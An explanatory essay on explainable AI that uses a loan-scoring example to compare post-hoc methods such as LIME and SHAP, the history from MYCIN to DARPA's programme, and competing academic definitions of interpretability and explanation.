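# Explainable AI: competing definitions and what social science adds

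## What explainable AI is and what it is asked to do

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. These systems range from bank software that scores loan applications to chatbots that give reasons for their answers. Researchers dispute what "interpretable", "transparent" and "explainable" mean and how the terms relate. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) avoid this dispute by defining the field by its shared goal of making AI understandable to people, whatever technical means are used. This loose definition covers both researchers who build simple models and those who develop ways to explain complicated ones.

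Most of the systems in question use a learned model. A model is a procedure that turns inputs, such as facts about a loan applicant, into an output, such as a score. In older software, a programmer wrote the procedure line by line. In machine learning, the programmer picks a general form with adjustable numbers, and a training program tunes those numbers until the outputs fit past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and people may never have read it. That hardly matters with three or four adjustable numbers, because anyone can look at them. But a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of small weighted sums, may have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, none of which a loan officer would recognise as a reason for the score.

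A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. This can be because the model is too complex to understand or because it is secret, since a company may refuse to disclose even a very simple formula.

### A loan application

Take a lender that scores each applicant with this formula, counting money in thousands of euros:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − 0.8 × debts

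The lender approves a loan if the applicant scores 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, 3 years in the job and debts of 10. The score is 20 + 6 − 8 = 18, so the lender refuses the loan. Software like this, which makes or advises on decisions about people, is called a decision system.

The formula is an interpretable model, meaning one built so that a person can follow how it reaches an output. Here, anyone can redo the sum by hand. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, in this case 20 for income, 6 for years in the job and −8 for debts. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different. For example, with debts of 7.5, the score would have been exactly 20 and the lender would have approved.

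The attribution of −8 shows that debts lowered the score, but not how much the applicant would need to repay. The counterfactual gives that amount but leaves out the other factors. It is also only one of several counterfactuals, since an income of 44 or a fourth year in the job would also have been enough. Even with this small formula, the lender has to choose what to tell the applicant.

### The same loan with a black box

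Suppose the lender now replaces the formula with a neural network. Liao and Varshney list the usual reasons for doing this: better performance on the data at hand, less human effort in preparing the inputs, and ready-made software. They add that better performance is not guaranteed, because interpretable models can often do about as well on well-structured data with meaningful features. Loan records are roughly that kind of data.

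The network also returns 18 for our applicant, but the lender can no longer redo a sum to see why. It needs a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate procedure produces after the fact. One popular procedure, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights serve as the explanation. Another, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), divides the score among the inputs using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A third approach trains a small decision tree or rule list to imitate the black box across all applicants.

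Most such procedures are approximate, so their explanations can differ in faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. For example, a network might subtract 0.8 points for each thousand euros of debt above 9,000 euros, but only 0.4 points for each thousand below that. A procedure that tries debts between 9,500 and 10,500 euros will find a weight of 0.8, which is correct for every case it has tried. Using that weight, the lender repeats the earlier advice that reducing the debt to 7,500 euros would be enough. The applicant repays 2,500 euros, applies again, scores 19.4 and is refused a second time, because the debt would have had to fall to 6,000 euros.

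Somebody could have caught that error by running the network once with debts of 7.5. An attribution is harder to check, because no single run can confirm or refute a figure like −8. Researchers have proposed measures of faithfulness to detect faulty explanations, but Liao and Varshney concede that the field still lacks principled ways to identify and communicate the limits of post-hoc explanations. They still defend approximation for some purposes. Someone who only wants to predict what a system will do next may manage with a rough rule, whereas someone diagnosing a fault may need the whole causal chain.

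### Who asks, and for what

Liao and Varshney distinguish five audiences for an AI system's explanations: model developers, business owners, decision-makers who use the system's advice, people affected by the decisions, and regulators. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists nearly the same five.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) says developers mainly want explanations for quality assurance, which includes testing, debugging and making the application more robust. For example, a developer who sees an attribution of −8,000 for debts will guess at once that somebody entered the amount in euros instead of thousands of euros. Explanations used this way can be unpolished and technical, provided they are faithful to the model.

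A loan officer who receives the score as advice must instead decide whether to follow it in each case. A doctor faces the same decision with a program that estimates patients' risks. Liao and Varshney point out that the doctor's needs also change over time. The doctor needs a general overview when the program is first introduced, then an explanation of its estimate for a particular patient during treatment.

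Regulators want to check that firms follow the rules. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes explainability in *Managing explanations* (2025) as essential for transparency, accountability, compliance and consumer trust. In August 2025 its innovation arm joined the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in Project Noor, which plans to build prototype explanation tools for financial supervision (law firm A&O Shearman, *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models*, 2025). *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formal, thorough documentation regulators and auditors tend to want may conflict with the simplicity that end users look for.

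The applicant wants either to get the loan next time or to contest the refusal. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" for people subject to automated decisions. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* classes everyone involved in a process that the system affects as "users", which puts the applicant in the same group as the loan officer and the director of the bank. That grouping seems too coarse, because the officer needs to know whether the score is right, while the applicant may care more about whether it is fair.

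All of these techniques are also limited in what they can do about fairness. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites computer scientist Ed Felten's list of four complaints that people make about algorithms: that they are confidential, complex, unreasonable or unjust. Techniques for explaining models help mainly with complexity. Our applicant can follow every step of the original formula and still ask why one more year in a job should count for as much as 4,000 euros of income, because the formula doesn't include a reason.

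### From expert systems to language models

Research on explanation is older than the learned models it now deals with. In the 1970s and 1980s it concerned expert systems, programs that applied rules their builders had collected from human specialists. The best known, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford and advised physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. Under one of its rules, if an organism was round and its gram stain, a standard laboratory test, was negative, MYCIN concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism was *Neisseria*.

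MYCIN's builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group then saw that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session with the later version in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When the program printed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the user typed WHY. The program displayed the rule that needed the answer and separated the conditions already established from the one still open. A second WHY displayed the goal behind that rule. Typing HOW showed where an earlier finding came from, which in one case was the user's answer to question 11.

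The text on the screen was a translation of the rules that produced the advice, so faithfulness was hardly an issue, but users were still dissatisfied. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a rule that a patient with an infection who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal one. MYCIN could print the rule but had no information on why living there mattered. William Clancey, who worked on the system, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that only a deeper model of the disease could support such rules. By the late 1980s researchers had a name, the "recap as explanation" myth, for the belief that replaying a program's steps explains its advice.

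Physicians did want explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a medical advice program from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions to physicians ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45. These were not typical doctors, since more than half had signed up for a course on medical computing, but Teach and Shortliffe found no marked differences between subgroups on this scale. The survey also measured only what physicians wanted, and better explanations would not have fixed MYCIN's other problems. Mueller and colleagues mention that hospital wards had no terminals and that a consultation took 20 minutes.

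The builders later listed five reasons for a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They linked persuasion to responsibility, since physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice and must understand why it is sound. But an explanation can persuade without informing. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a system that justifies its advice by citing the eminent physicians who contributed to it.

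Interest in explanation faded along with expert systems, and Mueller and colleagues call the time from the early 1990s to the early 2010s the "Explainability Winter". DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to revive it. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for teams that might apply for funding, set the goal that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" is important because Gunning wanted users to know, among other things, when the system fails and when to trust it, so a good explanation should sometimes lower a user's trust. As well as asking users whether they liked the explanations, evaluators were to check whether users could predict what the system would do and whether they performed their own tasks better.

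Research in DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) blame the programme for making post-hoc methods the mainstream and interpretable models an afterthought. That may be a fair description of the result, but the 2016 plan included interpretable models as one of three strategies, alongside neural networks with explainable features and simple models inferred from black boxes.

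DARPA had in mind analysts who sort through video and other data and operators who direct autonomous vehicles. The field now also covers large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and generate text. BIS counts them among the models that are often difficult to explain. Their output may run to pages instead of a single score, and they can also generate explanations of it. A lender could ask a language model why it recommended refusing a loan, and would get a fluent paragraph about the applicant's debts. That paragraph may not match the computation behind the recommendation. This is the problem of faithfulness again, except that the black box itself now produces the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues, who concentrate on neural networks and language models, find that researchers still disagree about whom explainable AI is for, what it should achieve and how to measure its success.

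Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that part of the problem was that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and urged the field to build on them. DARPA had also planned to draw on psychology, with eight to twelve teams building explainable systems and one summarising the psychology of explanation and turning it into a computational model. Mueller and colleagues, whose report came out of that psychological work, were more cautious than Miller about how much the field could borrow. They found no comprehensive theory of explanation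 in psychology, only a set of hypotheses, most of them tested on college students with simplified problems or on schoolchildren.

That leaves two questions open. What should count as explaining an AI system? And does research on people help to do it?

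## Conceptual analysis: competing definitions of interpretability and explanation

To judge whether a lender has explained why it refused a loan, we need some idea of what an explanation is, and researchers have proposed many definitions. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, collected 17 terms that papers often use interchangeably, including transparency, intelligibility, comprehensibility and justification. Most of the debate is about two of them, interpretability and explainability.

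The definitions are easier to compare on fixed cases. Suppose that three lenders refuse our applicant, each with a score of 18:

- The short formula is the one from the earlier example: 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − 0.8 × debts.
- The long formula is a sum of the same kind with 5,000 terms. Besides income, job and debts, it gives a weight to thousands of details in the applicant's bank records.
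- The network is a neural network that nobody can follow. A procedure like LIME has fitted a local approximation to it, which near our applicant happens to be the short formula. The loan officer sees that formula on the screen, but the network computes the score.

### One word, several ideas

Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined.

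Definitions of interpretability differ partly because people want different things from an interpretable model. Lipton lists trust, causal knowledge, confidence that the model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. He finds that in each case people ask for interpretability when accuracy on past cases, the usual measure of success, leaves out something they care about. One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. These patients died less often in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of that treatment.

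Lipton sorts the properties that people call interpretability into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from it after training. He divides transparency into three levels: understanding the whole model, its parts, or its training procedure.

A model is transparent as a whole, or *simulatable*, if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The short formula passes, since the sum takes a minute. The long formula takes almost 14 hours at ten seconds a term, so it fails on any sensible reading of "reasonable". Lipton admits that the word is subjective, but he thinks that human limits keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, because a weighted sum or a rule list can grow until it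 is less transparent than a small neural network. For a decision tree, the test can apply to the whole tree or to the path one applicant takes through it. A huge tree may have short paths, so an officer could check a single decision by hand without understanding the whole tree.

*Decomposability* is transparency of a model's parts, meaning that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The long formula is decomposable if its inputs are things like "overdrafts in March", but not if they are anonymous codes. Lipton warns against trusting the weights too much even when the inputs are meaningful. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Our weight of 2 for each year in a job could change similarly if the lender added the applicant's age.

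*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Both of our formulas are linear models, and mathematicians can prove that training such models arrives at a single best solution. For this to hold with 5,000 weights, the lender would need records of at least 5,000 loans, or an extra rule for choosing among equally good solutions. Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for modern neural networks.

The network therefore fails all three tests of transparency, and only post-hoc interpretability is left, which could be a verbal explanation, a picture, a similar past case, or the short formula on the officer's screen. Lipton does not dismiss such accounts, since people explain their own decisions this way without knowing what their brains are doing, and would fail the same tests. To call people interpretable because they can give reasons, and networks uninterpretable because nobody can follow the computation,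 is to use "interpretable" in two senses.

### Understanding by a person

Other definitions start from the person who has to understand. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) adapt a dictionary entry to define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it "in understandable terms". All three lenders could meet this definition with the right presentation. The definition also does not specify what "explain" and "understandable" mean, and Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

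Researchers had been relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", which gave them no way to compare, say, a model that uses few inputs with one that matches each case to a few typical ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed measuring interpretability with three kinds of test. The most demanding has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding kind gives laypeople a simplified task, in which they use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output or work out what would change it. The least demanding involves no people and counts something like the number of inputs a model uses, which makes sense only after earlier experiments have linked that count to human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a test would ideally treat the model itself and a post-hoc explanation alike, so neural networks are not ruled out.

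"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning", by Doshi-Velez and Kim, proposes a way to discover what interpretability consists of from experimental data. Researchers would fill a large table with tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance as entries, then search it statistically for hidden factors that make some tasks alike. These factors might include the user's available time, the user's expertise, and whether the question is global, about the model in general, or local, such as why a lender rejected one application. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the table would be expensive to fill, since every cell needs its own study.

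Miller's definition of interpretability is based on Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), they considered systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human". Miller changed this to "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", the wording that *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) quotes and adopts.

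The change makes interpretability a matter of degree rather than a property that a system has or lacks, so one model can be more interpretable than another. It also means that the observer has to understand only the cause of a decision, not the system's operations. Someone who could never check the long formula might still learn that an unpaid bill took nine points off the score and that the applicant would have passed without it. Not everyone who cites Miller limits interpretability to decisions, however. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) defines it as the degree to which people can comprehend a model or a decision.

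Miller treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms. He uses "explanation" for one way of achieving them, which is to explicitly explain a decision to a person. The other way is to make understandability one of the criteria by which the system chooses its decisions. A justification, for Miller, shows that a decision is good, whether or not it reflects how the system reached it. The lender could justify its refusal with figures showing that most borrowers with a score of 18 default, but the applicant would still not know where the 18 came from. Conversely, the attribution of −8 for debts helps to explain the score without showing that debts ought to count that much.

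*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) sets Miller's definition beside two others. Kim and colleagues require that a human can consistently predict the model's decisions, which is possible without knowing their causes. An officer may notice that the network refuses nearly everyone whose debts exceed a fifth of their income, and predict its decisions well, although the network is reacting to the late payments that such people tend to have. Conversely, someone who knows the long formula by heart knows the cause of every decision but cannot predict the next one without a day's arithmetic. Gilpin and colleagues call models explainable if they summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust or generate insight into causes. Because of the "or", an account that merely wins trust would qualify, which is strange given DARPA's aim that good explanations should sometimes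 lower trust.

Sokol and Flach give the most demanding definition. They define explainability as a process of reasoning that leads a selected group of people to understanding, given what those people already know. They use decision trees of different sizes to illustrate that being able to inspect a model is not enough, since a reader can inspect a large tree and still may not understand it. By this standard, a lender could give an applicant a correct, complete and well-written account and still have explained nothing if the applicant could not follow it.

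### Names for kinds of model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "interpretable" and "explainable" for two different ways of building a system. An interpretable model is one whose form the designer has constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. "Explainable" machine learning means building a black box and then a second model to explain it. One could accept this usage without accepting Rudin's argument that nobody should rely on explained black boxes for serious decisions, or accept the argument without the usage.

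Rudin thinks there can never be a general definition of interpretability because it depends on the domain. For data in tables, sparsity (having few terms) is often a useful guide, since people can handle only about five to nine things at once. The short formula is clearly interpretable by this standard. The long formula is harder to classify because it has 5,000 terms but satisfies two other constraints that Rudin lists, in that its terms are added together and more debt never raises the score. She describes a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained models, and the long formula presumably belongs near the lightly constrained end.

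Rudin wants people to stop calling formulas like the one on the officer's screen explanations of the network. She suggests "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead, because a second model can match the first model's outputs while using quite different inputs.

The 2026 glossary by Afroogh and colleagues mostly follows Rudin. It defines explainable AI as post-hoc methods only, and interpretable AI as a "glass box" that developers and domain experts understand directly and whose variables and mechanisms agree with scientific knowledge of the domain. It helpfully adds that opacity depends on the person. Developers may be unable to follow the computation, experts may see no scientific sense in it, and lay users may have no everyday understanding of it, so the same model can be a glass box for one group and a black box for another.

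Anyone who adopts the glossary's definition of explanation also accepts a good part of the case against explainable AI before looking at any evidence. Afroogh and colleagues reason that if the second model were completely faithful, the first would not be a black box and would need no explaining. It follows that every explanation in their sense is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They call their definitions provisional and do not claim to settle the field's usage.

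*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability by a model's structure and explainability by its scientific content, meaning whether people can connect the model with existing knowledge of the domain. Because interpretability depends on structure, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant. The standard formulas for the density of dark matter halos are also interpretable, since physicists know how each parameter affects the result, but they are not fully explainable, because nobody knows where their particular form comes from.

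MYCIN's rule about the San Joaquin Valley was in the same position, and so is our short formula, unless the lender can give reasons for the weights. An applicant who asks for those reasons wants an explanation in the physicists' sense, which transparency cannot provide.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) had already linked explanation to domain knowledge in the natural sciences, and another physics review, *Machine Learning for Multi-messenger Probes of New Physics and Cosmology* (2026), does so too. The two 2026 reviews still disagree about interpretability. In the multi-messenger review it always involves the data, whereas Gambhir and colleagues call it entirely independent of data.

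Gambhir and colleagues conflict most sharply with Rudin. They hold that models which are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist, because one has to interpret some part of a model before connecting it with anything. In Rudin's vocabulary, explainable machine learning is entirely about such models. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Gambhir and colleagues count approximating a model's inner workings as a degree of interpretability, so for them the network with the short formula beside it is already slightly interpretable. But the two sides could also disagree about whether an approximation gives anyone an understanding of the model at all, which is a question of substance.

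### Definitions tied to an observer or a use

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a general framework for generating explanations, identifies three positions on how interpretability and explainability relate. Some authors think that a transparent model can explain its outputs by default. Others, who would include Gambhir and colleagues, think that explainability implies interpretability but not the reverse. A third group, including Miller, treats the terms as synonyms.

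Zhong's own definitions make both terms relative to people. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable. Zhong applies the terms separately to the data, the model, the result and the explanation itself. For the network, the officer cannot interpret the model, the lender can explain the result, and the applicant can interpret the explanation. These judgments are compatible because each concerns a different object, though they would look contradictory if all of them were about "the interpretability of the system".

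The drawback is that we learn little about an account from knowing that it meets these definitions. It only has to be intended to make the result understandable, so the bad advice to repay 2,500 euros in the earlier example would count as an explanation. Zhong accepts this and leaves faithfulness and actual understanding to separate tests.

Sheh and Monteath's *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (posted in 2026, but apparently written around 2018) classifies explanations by source, depth and scope, to identify what kind a given application requires. An explanation is introspective if it comes from the process that produced the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from outside that process. Its depth depends on whether it covers only how the model used the input data or also how training produced the model. Its scope is "justification" if it concerns particular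 decisions and "teaching" if it is more general. A justification in this sense, unlike in Miller's, need not show that the decision was good.

Different uses therefore require different kinds of explanation. An investigator or a compliance officer needs an introspective explanation. Sheh and Monteath suggest that the owner of a service robot that has taken a surprising route may be better off with a plausible account that is easy to accept than with the true one. They attribute much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are explainable to such differences. People who only expect to hear which inputs mattered consider the networks explainable, while people who expect the actual decision process do not. An introspective source is not enough by itself, because a printout of every weight and activation in the network would qualify but nobody could use it.

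### Does the field need one concept?

Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" and its relatives lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can check whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three things one might have to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. An account of the inner workings need not supply those reasons. Krishnan compares receiving such an account to asking a person why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

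Krishnan's second argument is that interpretability is a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. A regulator who worries that the network discriminates against women could compare its decisions for men and women with similar finances, without examining how it works internally. If the regulator calls the problem a lack of interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept.

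Doshi-Velez and Kim had given a partial answer three years earlier. They agree that many systems need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because people have studied and tested the problem thoroughly, as with postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify the goal, which they distinguish from uncertainty that can be quantified, such as doubt about a missile's position. A lender can test for discrimination by sex, but it cannot test for unfair patterns that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a hospital might not think to test whether a pneumonia model favours people with asthma. An explanation may reveal such patterns.

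Finding unforeseen faults is a good reason to keep asking for explanations, but it is a specific purpose and does not justify the general term "interpretability". A lender who names that purpose has a better idea of what to ask for than one who asks for interpretability.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend a general concept of interpretability. They reply to Krishnan that the existence of other solutions does not make a definition pointless, and they blame the confusion on treating explanation, understanding and interpretation as the same thing. They argue that four standard accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science all apply to neural networks. In the oldest, which Hempel and Oppenheim developed in the late 1940s, one explains a phenomenon by deducing it from particular facts and at least one law.

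In the long formula, the 5,000 weights serve as the law, the applicant's records are the facts, and the 18 follows by arithmetic. More terms make the deduction longer but no less valid. The same is true of the network, whose weights also fix its output exactly. Erasmus and colleagues examine an 18-layer network that assesses the density of breast tissue in mammograms. They conclude that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but never makes an output less explainable. Understanding, unlike explanation, depends on the person trying to understand.

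On this account, interpreting an explanation means turning it into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may cover fewer cases than the old one or only approximate it, and the short formula on the officer's screen does both.

The lender with the long formula can do better by adding up its terms in groups and reporting, say, 21 for income and savings, 4 for employment and −7 for borrowing. These subtotals sum to exactly 18, so they give the applicant a short, faithful account of a calculation that nobody would redo by hand, though the applicant has to take the subtotals on trust. In a neural network, the effect of one input generally depends on the others, so the effects don't add up this way. Simulatability puts the long formula and the network in the same class, so it seems a poor guide to what the two lenders can offer.

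Many people will object that a list of millions of weights explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues reply that one cannot understand a thing without having an explanation of it, but one can have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do. The position is consistent, although they acknowledge that readers may find it hard to accept. It also shifts the difficulty from defining "explanation" to defining "understanding". Patients and loan applicants who ask for an explanation want to understand, and Erasmus and colleagues report little consensus among philosophers on what understanding requires beyond having an explanation. The "law" in these deductions is also only the lender's own set of weights. It explains why the software printed 18 but not why debts should lower the score, which is the kind of explanation the physicists mean.

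### The verdicts side by side

The following table applies the definitions to the three lenders. Several verdicts are judgement calls, because the definitions leave room for them.

| Definition | Short formula | Long formula | Network with the short formula as local approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability | Yes | No | No |
| Lipton: decomposability | Yes | If every input has a plain meaning | No |
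| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes, with enough data | No |
| Lipton: post-hoc interpretability | Possible, hardly needed | Possible | Yes |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable presentation | Almost certainly | Needs a test with people | Needs a test with people |
| Miller: observer understands the cause of the decision | To a high degree | Depends on the presentation | Only if the formula gives the real cause |
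| Sokol and Flach: audience reaches understanding | If the audience can follow the sum | Only with help, such as subtotals | Possible, if the formula gives real insight |
| Rudin: interpretable model | Yes | Doubtful: additive but not sparse | No, only "explainable" |
| Afroogh and colleagues: interpretable AI | If the weights fit knowledge of credit | Doubtful | No, only "explainable AI" |
| Gambhir and colleagues: interpretability | High | Lower | Slight |
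| Gambhir and colleagues: explainability | If the lender can give reasons for the weights | The same, for 5,000 weights | If the approximation connects with knowledge of credit |
| Zhong: model, result and explanation judged separately | All clear to most observers | Model unclear, result explainable | Model unclear, result explainable, explanation clear |
| Sheh and Monteath: source | Introspective | Introspective, but too long to use | Post-hoc rationalisation |
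| Erasmus and colleagues: explainable output | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its weights; the formula is an interpretation |

Not everyone would call even the short formula interpretable, because some definitions require reasons for the weights. People who want to follow every step disagree about the long formula with people who only need each part to make sense. For the network, the answer depends heavily on whether one is judging the model, the decision or the text on the screen.

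### Which disagreements matter

Many of these conflicts would disappear if people defined their terms. Rudin and Zhong could agree on every fact about the network (nobody can follow it, the formula matches its output for applicants similar to this one, an officer can read the formula) and still disagree about whether to call the result explainable. This disagreement causes little trouble for a reader who checks each paper's definitions.

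Competing definitions do more harm when a term is used without its definition. If a regulator told banks to use "explainable" models, one bank could buy a network with LIME attached, in line with Rudin's usage, while another looked for economic reasons why debt leads to default, in line with the physicists'. The same problem affects the debate over whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Erasmus and colleagues remove that trade-off by defining explainability so that complexity does not reduce it. But they allow for a trade-off between accuracy and understandability, so their definition does not help a doctor faced with a complex network.

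Evidence that people understand an explanation can also be mistaken for evidence that they understand the model. If loan officers in an experiment understand the formula on the screen, this shows that the explanation was clear, but not that they understand the network. A paper could report either finding as "improved interpretability".

Even people who define "interpretability" and "explanation" have trouble keeping the terms straight, and another proposal for how to use them is unlikely to change that. Afroogh and colleagues use "explanation attempt" for making decisions understandable to end users and "interpretation attempt" for finding out how a model really works, yet their glossary classifies mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's components produce its outputs, as an explanation attempt. Sheh and Monteath swap the labels for depth and scope when discussing forensic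 uses. *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, a systematic review of published definitions, describes the two concepts as overlapping regions of a larger space that nobody can cleanly separate.

Even after their terms are translated, the definitions differ on what people must understand, who must understand it, and for what purpose. On the first question, Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests distinguishing kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning one wants to explain and which part one uses to explain it. For example, one could explain the network's score by its weights, its behaviour on similar applicants, or the old loans in its training data, and knowing one of these does not give you the others.

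Audience and purpose then narrow the choice. A developer needs the actual computation, but a loan applicant who plans to reapply needs only a reliable prediction of what change would be enough for approval. An applicant who contests the refusal needs to know whether the lender had good reasons, which is justification in Miller's sense. An explanation that serves one of these people may fail the other two.

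The definitions also differ on whether an explanation has to be true. An explanation might lead an applicant to blame debts for a refusal when the network ignored debts. The applicant would not have understood the cause of the decision, so the explanation would fail by Miller's definition, however clear it was. It could still pass by Zhong's. A study that only asks people whether an explanation made sense to them cannot show whether it was true.

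Conceptual analysis is good at exposing such gaps. It can show that two papers don't really contradict each other, or that a conclusion follows from a definition rather than from evidence. It cannot establish whether officers would make sense of 5,000 terms grouped into subtotals, which requires testing officers, or what a lender owes an applicant, which is a moral and legal matter. It also inherits unsolved problems of philosophy. Beisbart (2022) points out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that what interpretability is depends on what explanation and understanding are.

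The officer reads a simple formula that agrees with the network for applicants like this one. Rudin would call the formula a summary of the network's predictions, and Erasmus and colleagues would call it an interpretation of an explanation. This dispute is about more than words, and it can begin without an experiment. Whether the officer now knows why the network refused the loan depends on how closely the formula must resemble the network to explain it.

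## Philosophical argument: whether a simplified copy of a model explains it

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter argued in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that simplified copies of a black box, such as the formula on the officer's screen, work like scientific models and are therefore useful to experts but risky for everyone else.

The argument starts from the fact that most explainable AI methods produce approximations. Scientists rely on approximations too. Schools teach Newtonian physics and engineers build with it, although it breaks down at very large and very small scales. GPS, for example, would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Using Newtonian physics does little harm because physicists know where it stops working.

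People who use a simplified copy of a black box need to know where it matches the original. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted a model's properties into those that match the real thing, those that don't, and those that nobody has checked. In our example, the formula's weight of 0.8 for debts matches the network above 9,000 euros but not below that. Nobody has checked whether its weight for income holds for someone who earns twice as much.

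An expert who knows these limits can use the copy to answer many what-if questions, more than an explanation of one decision would, but an applicant who doesn't may mistake the formula for a description of the whole network. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the usefulness of such copies to non-experts "highly questionable". They add that the field has generally avoided testing its approximations and working out where they hold.

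This objection is about missing information, so a lender could in principle address it by printing the tested range beside the formula. Our applicant would then have had a reason to doubt the advice to repay 2,500 euros. It takes experiments to find out whether people notice and use such warnings.

### Legs and wings

A copy that gives each feature a single weight has two further problems, which Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate with an example adapted from Miller. The first is curvature. Suppose you believe that an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you hear that it has three wings, you will probably still think it is a bee that has lost one. If you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. No single weight per wing fits both cases, because taking away one wing has no effect and taking away two has a large one. The network's changing weight for debts is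 another example of curvature.

The other problem is that features can interact. You would call the animal a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. Let 1 mean that you believe it is a spider and 0 that you don't. If a method starts from the bee and changes one feature at a time, changing either the legs or the wings leaves the value at 0, so each feature gets a weight of 0. If it starts from the spider, changing either feature lowers the value to 0, so each gets a weight of 1. SHAP averages over the possible orders of the two changes and gives each feature a weight of ½. All three answers follow correctly from their starting points, and Mittelstadt and colleagues see no reason to prefer one weighting scheme in advance.

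A weight also depends on what the method compares the applicant with. A method can delete a word from a document to measure its effect, but it can only replace a salary in a loan application with another salary. In the short formula, debts of 10 contribute −8 compared with no debts, −4 compared with debts of 5, and nothing compared with debts of 10.

Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore favour counterfactual explanations. A program can compute these exactly by running the black box on changed data, so the quality of an approximation hardly matters. However, the alternative the program returns may not be the one the applicant cares about.

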